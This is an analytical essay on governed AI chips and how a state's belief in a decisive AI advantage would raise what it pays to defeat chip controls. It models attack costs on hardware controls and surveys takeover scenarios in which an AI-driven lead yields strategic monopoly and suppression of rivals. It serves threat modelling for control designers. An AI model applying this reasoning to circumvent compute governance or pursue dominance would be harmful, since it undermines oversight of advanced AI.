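# How beliefs about decisive strategic advantage change what a state will pay for AI compute

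## What a state gains by breaking a governed AI chip

A governed chip is an AI chip with built-in controls that limit or report who uses it, where, and for what. AI chips are the processors that companies link by the thousand to train large AI models and then use to run those models for customers. American firms design most of the advanced ones, and since October 2022 the United States has sharply restricted their sale to China. Those restrictions are hard to enforce once a chip has left the country. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that neither exporters nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds a chip by then, and that a smuggler can set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars. Controls inside the chip would move part of the enforcement into the hardware.

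A government that holds governed AI chips and wants to use them freely has a reason to spend money on defeating the controls, and whoever designs the controls needs some idea of how much it would spend. Defeating the controls gives the government unlocked compute, which is computing power it can use as it likes. The amount it spends to get this is the break cost.

### Three kinds of control

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) describes a usage licence for AI chips that works much like the key for paid software. A hardened security module checks for a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and blocks the chip if the key has lapsed. In a metered variant, the chip uses up its licence as it computes, then slows down or turns off.

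A location check monitors the chip without stopping it. Servers at known places exchange a short signal with the chip, and the time this takes limits how far away the chip can be. That limit can be enough to confirm that a chip is not in China without revealing its address.

Limits on linking chips allow high-speed communication only among a set number of chips. The owner can still do ordinary scientific computing or run finished models, but cannot join thousands of chips into one machine. The chips therefore cannot supply frontier training compute, which is enough computing power to train the most capable AI models.

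An attacker's gain depends on which control it breaks. A chip without a valid usage licence does nothing, so breaking the licence control gives the attacker all of the chip's computing power. A chip with a linking limit already does useful work for its owner, so breaking the limit adds only the ability to pool it with other chips. Defeating a location check adds no computing power, but it lets a smuggled chip keep working without anyone noticing where it is.

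### What exists at the end of 2026

Some of the technology for governing chips is already in use. On-chip security keeps unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But CNAS cautioned that companies do not typically design such features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop features that could.

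The most visible step since then came on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips. The tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), but it does not restrict them. A program on the server reads data from the chips and passes it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs (TecnoAndroid, 2026, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*). Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. It has also not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties would be (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

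As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act, which would write such checks into American law, is close to passing. It was introduced in Congress in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby, *Chip Security Act*). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The final text was not yet public.

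An earlier version gives a fair idea of the scope. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed wording for the House defence bill that would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. (The bill as introduced allowed 180 days.) The mechanism could be a location check, a periodic on-site audit, or a trusted operator's statement that every chip is accounted for. The wording does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geographic lock, or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so a law enacted in December 2026 might not bring them before the end of 2030.

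Location checks are cheap to run. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. It also notes critics' objection that a state that controls its own network infrastructure could falsify the results.

Huizenga's text would require the department's later assessment to estimate the cost of tampering with the mechanisms at scale. The required items do not include an estimate of what success would be worth to whoever pays for the tampering, which also affects how much an attacker would spend.

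Usage licences and linking limits on exported AI chips remain proposals, so a state with a large stock of locked chips is still hypothetical. Its budget for breaking the locks is worth estimating now because engineers would have to choose how strong to make them years before the first such chip ships.

### The commercial rule and its ceiling

Makers of bank cards and transport passes have faced a similar problem for decades, and they consider protection sufficient if breaking it costs more than it yields. *The role of cost in the integration of security features*, a student essay on smart-card chips by Anagnostopoulos from the academic year 2013–14, argues that perfect protection may be impossible, so designers try to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It adds that attacking hardware is expensive enough that the rewards may not justify it. Those rewards are small per item but large in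 total. The essay puts the cost of making one smart-card chip at about 60 euro cents, but estimates that fraud on 1% of a billion transport cards could quickly cause losses in the millions.

For AI chips the rule gives a number as soon as the chips have a price. Suppose someone holds 100,000 locked chips, and the same chip without locks sells for $30,000. Nobody who unlocks chips in order to sell them can get more than the price of an ordinary unlocked one, so the whole stock yields at most

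100,000 × $30,000 = $3 billion.

By the commercial rule, controls that cost more than $3 billion to defeat are good enough. That ceiling assumes a round price of $30,000 per chip and scales with the price, so it would be $2 billion at $20,000 and $5 billion at $50,000. The actual gain would be lower, because buyers would want a discount on chips with broken locks and no warranty, and because unlocking a locked chip that still does some work adds less than its full price.

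The break cost has two parts, a fixed cost to find a method that works and a cost for each chip to apply it. Write *F* for the fixed cost, *c* for the cost per chip, *N* for the number of chips and *v* for the value that unlocking adds to each. Breaking the chips pays when

*F* + *cN* < *vN*.

In the table, *v* is set at $30,000. The other two values, a fixed cost of $100 million and a cost of $5,000 per chip, are invented.

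| Locked chips | Break cost | Break cost per chip | Most that resale could yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $105 million | $105,000 | $30 million |
| 10,000 | $150 million | $15,000 | $300 million |
| 100,000 | $600 million | $6,000 | $3 billion |

The attack breaks even at 4,000 chips, so it is a bad investment for a holder of 1,000 and an excellent one for a holder of 100,000.

Whether the cost of an attack is mostly fixed or mostly per chip depends on the type of attack. A software flaw or a stolen key may be expensive to obtain but costs almost nothing to reuse, while physical tampering takes labour and equipment for every chip. To deter a reseller with 100,000 chips through fixed cost alone, the designer would have to make the method cost $3 billion to find, and for a million chips $30 billion. A cost of $30,000 per chip would deter the reseller at any scale. Updates can raise the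 fixed cost somewhat. As CNAS notes, a licence that the owner must keep renewing also forces the owner to install security patches, so a flaw can stop working and the attacker then has to pay for a new one.

### Why the rule can fail for a state

The resale price caps a smuggler's budget because the smuggler makes money only by selling the chips. A government wants to use the chips, and the same cap would apply to it if it could buy them at that price, but export controls are meant to prevent this. A state's willingness to pay, the most it would give up to have the compute, can therefore be well above the chips' market price.

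A state may also value compute for the advantage it gives over a rival. How much that advantage matters depends on whether the government expects AI to produce one lasting winner or to spread gradually through the economy, as earlier technologies did. Suppose the state values each unlocked chip at $300,000, ten times the price, because of this advantage. The same 100,000 chips would then justify spending up to $30 billion. A break cost of $35,000 per chip would deter any reseller but not this state.

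States also have better means of breaking the chips. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings for on-chip controls, and a government that keeps the chips on its own soil and admits no inspectors is about as openly adversarial as an owner can be. Features that leave evidence of tampering are of little use if nobody inspects the chips. Anagnostopoulos observes that attacks on hardware often need a large number of identical chips, which can be hard to obtain. For an owner of 100,000 chips, ruining 1,000 in the laboratory uses up 1% of the stock, worth $30 million at the assumed price.

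A government has no reason to spend more on breaking a governed chip than it would on the cheapest other way to get the same compute or the same advantage, such as buying, smuggling, renting or making chips. Some of these alternatives are becoming harder to use. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Each alternative that closes raises the value of locked chips to a state that already has them.

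### An invented case

In this example, state A has 5 million H100-equivalents of AI compute and its rival has 45 million. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip used as a common unit of computing power, so 5 million H100-equivalents may be a smaller number of newer chips. State A also has another 100,000 chips that are locked. Each provides one H100-equivalent once unlocked and nothing before. Assuming that locked chips are useless overstates the gain from breaking the controls, since many real controls would leave the chips partly useful.

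Unlocking all 100,000 chips would raise A's compute by 2%, to 5.1 million. Its share of the two states' combined compute would rise from 10% to just under 10.2%, and its rival would still have almost nine times as much. If A wants to improve its position relative to its rival, the chips would help very little. But a government that thinks everything depends on the outcome might still pay a large sum for a small improvement, so we can't tell from the $3 billion resale ceiling whether A would pay more or less than that.

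What the estimate has to produce is A's attack budget, the money it would assign to breaking the chips as distinct from all its other spending on AI. The steps are these:

1. State what A believes about AI: that one side will win lastingly, or that the technology will spread and rivals can catch up.
2. Price extra training compute under each belief. This takes two quantities, the stake (the difference in value to A between winning and losing the contest) and the marginal value of compute (what one more chip is worth to A, given what it and its rival already have).
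3. Check the belief against what governments say about an AI race, bearing in mind that officials have reasons to exaggerate.
4. Check it against what governments pay for AI chips, and which chips they turn down.
5. Turn the value of the unlocked compute into an attack budget, with allowance for delay, for the chance that the attack fails, and for substitute routes.
6. Write the budget into the chip's threat model, the designer's statement of which attackers, with what resources, the product must withstand, and compare it with the attacker budgets that others have published.
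7. Test whether belief in a race ever leaves the budget without an upper limit.

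## Two beliefs about AI: one winner, or a normal technology

Governments disagree about what kind of technology AI is, and officials in the same government often disagree too. The winner-take-all belief is that the first state to reach some level of AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for lasting dominance over all rivals. The normal-technology belief is that AI changes the world gradually, as people and firms adopt it, and that rivals can catch up. Few people hold either belief in its pure form, so anyone estimating a state's budget has to start with where the state stands between them, defined precisely enough to calculate what it would pay.

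The debate uses two loosely defined terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does nearly all intellectual work as well as capable humans do. Superintelligence means AI that does it far better.

### How a lead in AI could become permanent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition, which requires advantages large enough for "complete world domination". Later writers explained how AI would confer such an advantage. Their argument has four steps and depends on all of them.

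In the first step, AI systems take over AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, picture a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and then 10,000 copies of it working around the clock. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) They point out that even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

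Next, a small lead becomes a large one. Suppose state A is six months ahead of state B, and automating research makes progress ten times as fast. In the six months before B automates too, A makes what would once have been five years of progress. A is still six months ahead on the calendar, but the gap in capability has grown tenfold, and it keeps growing if each generation of AI speeds up research further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* were reportedly read in Washington, thought it plausible that in a rapid enough acceleration "a lead of mere months could be decisive". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert views, quotes that line and calls this family of ideas the dominance doctrine.

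The lead then has to turn into military superiority. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure all at once. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps because its sensors reveal every submarine and mobile launcher, or because its missile defences stop whatever survives a first strike. Aschenbrenner expected a strategic monopoly, and suggested that robot factories might produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

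Finally, the leader stops everyone else from catching up. It could threaten or attack rival AI programmes until they shut down, then use AI surveillance to keep them from restarting.

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, of the research organisation RAND, are more guarded. Mitre presented their joint work to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). It describes five problems that AGI could pose: a sudden first-mover advantage from "decisive wonder weapons", a broader shift in the global balance of power, non-experts who can build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own account, and general instability. A government can plan for all five without expecting a single winner.

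In this argument, the first state to automate research needs chips to train its models, and then many more to run thousands of artificial researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. A government that accepts all four steps therefore has a reason to value each extra chip far above its price.

### Would the lead hold?

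Diminishing returns are an objection to the claim that research will speed up. Each further gain in capability may take more computing power and data than the last, which would make advancing the frontier more expensive than following behind. The usual reply is that AI systems could discover more efficient ways to train their successors, so that progress would no longer depend on ever more hardware. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen but note that the efficiency gains might themselves get harder to find, and the question remains unsettled.

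The answer greatly affects what the lead is worth. Suppose the same two states face a ceiling on progress, eight years' worth beyond the point of automation. A reaches the ceiling after about ten months, and B draws level six months later. A has had a window of about 16 months, and its advantage is worth only what it managed to do in that time.

Theft could close the gap even sooner. On a five-level scale of computer security, where only the top level withstands a determined attack by a leading state, observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. A rival can also copy much of a model's ability by training its own system on the model's answers, a method called distillation. But a copied model still needs chips to run, so if a state with a stock of locked chips stole a model, the chips would become more valuable.

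Alvin Graylin, who worked in the technology industry in the United States and China for 35 years, thinks the evidence already shows that leads in AI do not last. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a paper for the Asia Society, he says that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its export controls. He adds that Chinese developers sell models nearly as good as the American ones for about a tenth of the price, and that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. This is good evidence against the view that today's American lead is secure, but weaker evidence against the four-step argument, which concerns what happens once a laboratory has automated its research.

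In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reason from the assumptions of those who want to race. If AI improves gradually, rivals can keep pace, or see defeat coming and interfere, so a decisive military advantage requires a sudden leap in capability. But a sudden leap also leaves the least time to work out how to control the system, and losing control would be most dangerous with a system that can defeat the armed forces of great powers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that a runaway acceleration of research might produce an overwhelmingly powerful AI that no state controls.

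That objection lowers what a state should expect to gain from winning, but it is much less reassuring to a state that expects its rival to take the risk anyway.

### Would it defeat nuclear weapons?

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania commissioned, the political scientist James Fearon disputes the military step. He argues that a state with AGI would still be vulnerable to a nuclear-armed rival, because removing the threat would mean disabling virtually all of the rival's weapons in one attempt that nobody could rehearse.

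The rival would also adapt. It could cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks. Its generals could choose their routes of attack by tossing coins in private, which no AI could predict from the information it has. If missile defences became excellent, the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities in advance, as smugglers already do with drugs. Fearon uses North Korea to show how little size matters. It has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An economic boom driven by AI would not change that.

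He also objects to crediting AGI with any power that physics allows, because it could then overcome every defence and discussing policy would be pointless. He suggests asking what even a superintelligence could not do, such as predict the outcome of a complex event with no comparable cases to learn from.

Fearon's argument has limits, some of which he acknowledges. He mostly asks whether one state could seize another's territory, which subnuclear dominance would not require. A government whose power grid had just failed might hesitate to answer with nuclear weapons. He allows that AGI could weaken existing deterrents and set off a costly race to restore them. His countermeasures also take time, so they work better against gradual progress than against a leap. Even so, this looks like the weakest of the four steps, since the attacker has to succeed almost completely on the first try, while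 the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive.

But a state's budget depends on what its leaders believe, and they may not believe Fearon. In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that fear that a rival is about to gain a disarming first strike could lead a government to start a preventive war, even if such a strike is not technically feasible. The same fear could lead it to spend heavily on computing power.

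### Would rivals stand by?

Hendrycks and colleagues take the danger of a strategic monopoly seriously but doubt that anyone would achieve one. They expect other states to sabotage a project that came close, starting with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps bombing data centres. They call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

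Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leader. If spies can get into its project, rivals will keep up by stealing the results, but if spies cannot get in, rivals may use force. Aschenbrenner proposed that once it became clear that the United States would win, it could promise not to interfere in its adversaries' affairs and to share the peaceful benefits in return for an end to their programmes. This assumes that the adversaries would trust the promise and would not strike while the result was still in doubt.

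Sabotage matters to the attack budget because it can substitute for buying chips. A state that fears losing can spend money on slowing its rival as well as on catching up, and a small cyber operation might cost less than the chips needed to make the same difference.

These objections all suggest that racing is a bad idea for everyone, but they do not show that compute is worthless to a state whose rival is racing. Both sets of critics use simple games in which two states each choose whether to race. The table gives state A's payoffs, and only their order within each column matters.

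| | The case for racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Only A races | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the case for racing, A does better by racing, whatever B does. Once Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoffs to allow for catastrophe and for doubts about the prize, A gains nothing by racing alone, and in the third column it loses a great deal. But in every column, A is better off racing if B races. They do not offer this as advice, partly because human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, which their numbers do not take into account.

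So the critics' case lowers the value of compute most for a state that expects its rival to hold back. China's public statements and purchases can help determine whether it sees itself as racing.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could convince itself to gamble on building superintelligence. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that its rival will, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will build. This reasoning works even if both probabilities are small.

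### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for the other belief is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies because both transformed society over decades while people stayed in control of them.

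They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and adopting those products. Inventions can come quickly, but adoption is only as fast as organisations can change. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came only after owners had rebuilt their factories and reorganised the work, which took decades. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients, which missed about two-thirds of cases when doctors used it.

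If they are right, a country gains from AI mainly by using it widely and well, and having the best model a few months before others matters little. They also prefer resilience to denial. They class export controls on hardware as nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands, and think such measures will be hard to enforce as know-how spreads and training gets cheaper. They think governments should instead put their effort into defences that work whoever has the technology, such as better computer security. Governed chips are also a form of denial, so a state that shares this outlook would see less to gain from breaking them.

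The military evidence partly supports the same conclusion. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compared AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and concluded that it was unlikely to produce military dominance quickly. Graylin notes that certifying a model for American national-security work can take more than a year, and cites reports that the planners of recent US operations against Iran used a 20-month-old model.

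The main reply is that the four-step argument requires only that a few laboratories automate their own research, not that AI spread through the whole economy, and these laboratories are among the fastest adopters. Governments can also hurry a weapons programme in ways that hospitals cannot hurry a diagnostic tool. A defender of the normal view could answer that AI research has slow parts too, since large experiments take time and scarce computing power, and that weapons still have to be manufactured. The two sides disagree about how many people and organisations have to change their habits before AI becomes decisive.

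The preference for resilience also has a problem, because defenders are often slow to adopt new technology. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that operators of power grids and water systems sometimes leave known software flaws unrepaired for years, or even decades, since they cannot switch the systems off to update them. If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the protections they recommend may also arrive slowly.

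Katzke and Futerman accept that AGI might bring its advantages gradually, to whoever spreads it best through the economy. They attribute a decisive advantage only to a superintelligence that arrives in a sudden leap. On those terms, a government could hold both beliefs, treating AI as a normal technology for the next few years and a decisive advantage as a possibility after that.

A country that sees AI as a normal technology still needs chips to run AI for its hospitals, offices and armed forces, and will need more as adoption spreads. But it would value those chips roughly as it values other productive equipment, according to the worth of what they produce.

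### Eight worlds from three questions

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman break the choice into three questions in a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay. Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman was a law student who had built AI systems for the American government. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a repost of the essay.

They ask three questions. The first is whether AI will advance to superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged", meaning very good at some things, poor at others, and held at some limit for a long time. The second is whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough. The third is whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on putting existing AI to use. Each question has two answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

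| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What they advise Washington on spending and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project; tighten export controls as far as enforcement allows |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Keep research spending high without a mobilisation; guard compute, models and talent |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively; chip controls may only buy time |
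| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Weigh restraint against using a brief lead |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Spend steadily, below emergency levels; keep export controls but watch their cost to sales abroad |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for safety and broad prosperity |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems worldwide; chip controls do less good and could backfire |
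| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Let investment follow expected revenue |

The winner-take-all belief is an extreme form of World 1 in which catching up is impossible. Sullivan and Feldman treat this as a limiting case and do not assume it. World 8 is the normal-technology belief, or close to it.

They wrote for the state that imposes the controls, but a state that wants to break those controls can use the same questions to work out what an unlocked chip is worth. The first two questions matter most.

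If superintelligence is coming and catching up is hard, compute could be worth many times its price. Its value depends on why catching up is hard. Sullivan and Feldman list hardware, expertise, data and talent among the possible reasons. A state held back by hardware would pay a great deal to free 100,000 chips, but freeing more chips would do little for a state that lacks the people to use them well.

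If superintelligence is coming and catching up is easy, what a state will pay for compute again depends on how it catches up. A state that keeps up by stealing or distilling models needs less frontier training compute, but it still needs chips to run the copies. If it keeps up by making good chips of its own, a locked foreign chip is worth no more to it than a domestic one. Sullivan and Feldman say export controls on chips would then become "essentially useless", and so would breaking them.

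If AI is bounded but catching up is hard, a state would still be willing to pay more than the market price for chips it cannot buy. It would be paying for economic growth and a somewhat better military over many years, with no single prize at the end to raise the amount. If AI is bounded and easy to copy, a chip is worth about what its output would sell for, so the $3 billion that resale could yield from 100,000 chips would be a fair guide to what even a government would pay.

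### When a belief sets chip policy

In December 2025 President Trump said his administration would license exports to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, though not the company's best. Sullivan told the *New York Times* that the decision was "nuts". Two months later the Brookings commentary *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) defended the decision.

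The commentary's argument rests explicitly on a belief about AI. The United States began restricting advanced chips in 2022 because officials thought that more computing power would keep producing better AI. If superintelligence were near and could be reached only with American chips, delaying China by a few years could give the United States a permanent lead. The commentary argues that by February 2026, progress from scale alone had stalled and Chinese firms were building comparable coding models on domestic chips. If so, strict controls would cost American companies a huge market for very little benefit.

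The claim of a scaling wall is disputed. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that many leaders of frontier laboratories expect scaling laws to hold, with models improving at a predictable rate as their size, training data and computing power grow. If that is right, he thinks superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. But the laboratories are not neutral. Graylin points out that AI companies and their investors gain commercially from the idea of a decisive race.

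Graylin's own paper, which cites figures from April 2026, also describes a result that is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI progress has hit a wall. Mythos, a new model from the American developer Anthropic, had drawn wide attention for its skill in cybersecurity. Graylin adds that OpenAI's GPT 5.5, which anyone could use, did about as well on newer benchmarks. The episode suggests that AI was still improving in at least one field and that a lead there could be short, but it is weak evidence about whether superintelligence is close.

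The commentary also merges the questions of whether AI leads to superintelligence and whether it is hard to copy, which Sullivan and Feldman keep separate. It concludes that export controls lose their point if superintelligence is distant. But in Sullivan and Feldman's World 5, AI is bounded, catching up is hard, and export controls are still worth having. The argument for looser controls depends more on its evidence that Chinese firms can keep up than on AI progress reaching a plateau. Graylin's estimate of a gap of two or three months, if it is right, supports the claim that they can keep up.

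This result depends heavily on one disputed belief, that AI progress will stall. A state that based its chip-breaking budget on the same belief would spend too little if progress did not stall.

### Recording the belief as probabilities

Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to pick the world they think most likely, test each policy against the other possible worlds, and update the probabilities as evidence comes in. To estimate what another state would pay, it is better to give every view a probability from the start, because an unlikely world in which chips are enormously valuable can account for most of the estimate.

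The four-step argument gives a way to find the probability of the winner-take-all view. Give each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, then multiply. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will automate AI research within the planning period, a 40% chance that a lead would then grow out of reach, a 25% chance that it would defeat nuclear deterrence, and a 60% chance that the winner would keep its position. The chance of a single lasting winner is

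0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.03, or 3%.

Someone who gives each of the four steps 90% gets only 66% for all four together. The method is easy to misuse because the steps depend on one another. A person who imagines research already moving ten times as fast should reconsider how well Fearon's countermeasures would work, and might well raise the 25%. Multiplying four sceptical first impressions without adjusting them this way makes the result too small.

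The probability then goes into the price. In the earlier example a state valued an unlocked chip at $300,000 for the advantage it gave over a rival, and its market price was $30,000. Suppose the higher figure holds if AI will produce one winner and the lower one in every other world. If *p* is the probability of one winner, the average value of a chip is

$30,000 + *p* × $270,000.

| Probability of a single winner | Average value of an unlocked chip |
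|---|---|
| 0% | $30,000 |
| 2% | $35,400 |
| 5% | $43,500 |
| 20% | $84,000 |
| 50% | $165,000 |

A state that thought the winner-take-all view only 2% likely would still find it worth paying $35,000 to break each chip. This result depends on the $300,000 figure, which is invented and still needs a proper estimate. Two possible worlds are also too few, and a fuller analysis would add separate cases for superintelligence that rivals soon copy and for a race that ends with nobody in control.

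An average also assumes that somebody weighs the views against one another, which may not happen in a divided government. If a fifth of its officials are sure that there will be one winner and the rest are sure that there won't, the state's spending depends on which officials control the money, rather than reflecting a 20% chance of one winner. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which people advised the US government on a sudden AGI crisis. Those who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage urged a more aggressive response that would have meant bypassing normal procedures. An intelligence service whose leaders hold that view might fund an attack on governed chips from its own budget while the finance ministry regards AI as a normal technology.

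So the record should include who holds the belief, the date by which they expect the event, the date of the record itself, and the evidence that would change it. For the first two questions, useful signs include whether the gap between the leading laboratories is widening or narrowing, and how long rivals take to reproduce a new capability.

A chip designer can't know what a foreign government believes, so it will have to work with a range of probabilities. From 2% to 20%, the figures above imply that unlocking 100,000 chips is worth between about $3.5 billion and $8.4 billion, before allowing for delay, failure or a cheaper route to the same compute.

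## Putting a price on extra training compute under each belief

Two calculations, one for each belief, can replace the invented figure of $300,000 per unlocked chip. Under the normal-technology belief, the price depends on what a chip earns. Under the winner-take-all belief, it depends on how much a chip adds to the chance of winning. The dollar values that follow are also illustrations, since nobody has measured the inputs, but the same steps would work with better inputs.

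### A chip as a piece of equipment

Suppose a chip earns its owner $12,000 in its first year, after paying for electricity and staff. Newer chips push rents down, so the earnings fall by a quarter each year, and the owner scraps the chip after five years. Over that time it earns about $36,600. At a discount rate of 10% a year, those earnings are worth about $29,200 on the day of purchase.

This is close to the assumed market price of $30,000, as expected. If chips reliably earned much more than they cost, companies would buy more until the extra ones could be used only for less profitable work, or the manufacturer would raise the price. That adjustment fails in a state under export controls, because its companies can't buy more chips and some profitable work goes undone. If the same chip would earn $20,000 there in its first year, it is worth about $48,700. A government might add something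 for benefits that the chip's owner can't charge for, such as faster medical research. These corrections could double the price, but they probably wouldn't multiply it by ten.

This calculation does not depend on how many chips the rival has, because a hospital's AI system, for example, is equally useful either way.

### What one more chip adds to the chance of winning

Under the winner-take-all belief the rival's stock matters a great deal. Economists describe such situations with a contest success function, a formula that turns the resources of each side into a chance of winning. The best-known one is named after Gordon Tullock, who studied rent-seeking, the money people spend competing for a privilege such as a monopoly licence. If State A has compute *x* and its rival has *y*, A's chance of winning is

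*P* = *x*ʳ / (*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ).

The exponent *r* sets how much a lead in compute affects the chance of winning. With *r* = 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the compute, so a state with 10% of the chips wins one time in ten. With *r* = 4, the same state wins about one time in 6,600. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with an exponent above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with an exponent below 1 "poor-rewarding". It also notes that multiplying both sides' resources by the same number leaves the odds unchanged. This assumption fails for AI if superintelligence needs some minimum amount of computing power, because two states below the minimum have no chance, whatever their shares.

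Let *W* be the stake, the difference in value to A between winning and losing. If the rival's compute stays fixed, one more chip is worth

*W* × *r* × *P*(1 − *P*) / *x*.

The term *P*(1 − *P*) is largest when the contest is even and shrinks towards zero when either side is almost sure to win. The formula divides by *x* because one more chip is a smaller proportional gain for a state that already has many.

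In the invented case, A has 5 million H100-equivalents and its rival has 45 million. Take a stake of $10 trillion and *r* = 1. A's chance of winning is 10%, and one more chip is worth

$10 trillion × 1 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 5 million = $180,000.

The table repeats the calculation for other exponents, and for two states with 25 million each.

| *r* | A's chance with 5 million against 45 million | Value to A of one more chip | Value of one more chip if both have 25 million |
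|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | $187,500 | $50,000 |
| 1 | 10% | $180,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 1.2% | $48,000 | $200,000 |
| 4 | 0.015% | $1,200 | $400,000 |

A sharper contest, meaning a higher exponent *r*, makes each chip more valuable to evenly matched states but less valuable to a state far behind. For that state, an extra chip is worth about 1/150 as much at *r* = 4 as at *r* = 1. The leader gains less from an extra chip than the follower does at any exponent. At *r* = 1, one more chip is worth only $20,000 to the rival, which is less than it costs.

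### Why a sharp contest leaves a distant follower with so little

Suppose A unlocks its 100,000 chips. If *r* = 4, its chance of winning rises from one in 6,562 to about one in 6,060. That is an 8% increase, but the chance is so small to begin with that the chips are worth only about $126 million. If *r* = 1, the chance rises from 10% to 10.18%, and the same chips are worth $18 billion.

Someone who thinks that a small lead settles nearly everything should choose a high exponent, which makes a few more chips nearly worthless to a state that is nine to one behind. The people most convinced that a small lead is decisive therefore have the least reason to expect a distant follower to pay much for a small addition to its stock. At a stake of $10 trillion, no value of *r* makes a chip worth more than about $204,000 to A, and the peak comes at about *r* = 0.7, where compute only loosely determines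 the outcome.

A large addition is worth more per chip. With *r* = 4 and the rival fixed at 45 million chips, the value of one more chip to A rises as A catches up, peaks at about $237,000 when A has nearly 40 million, and then declines. Going from 5 million to 45 million would raise A's chance of winning from almost zero to a half, which is worth $5 trillion, or $125,000 for each of the 40 million added chips. So a government that expects to catch up through its own factories should value its locked chips at the position it expects to reach, where they might help to tip an even contest. A government that expects to stay far behind should use the lower figure for that position.

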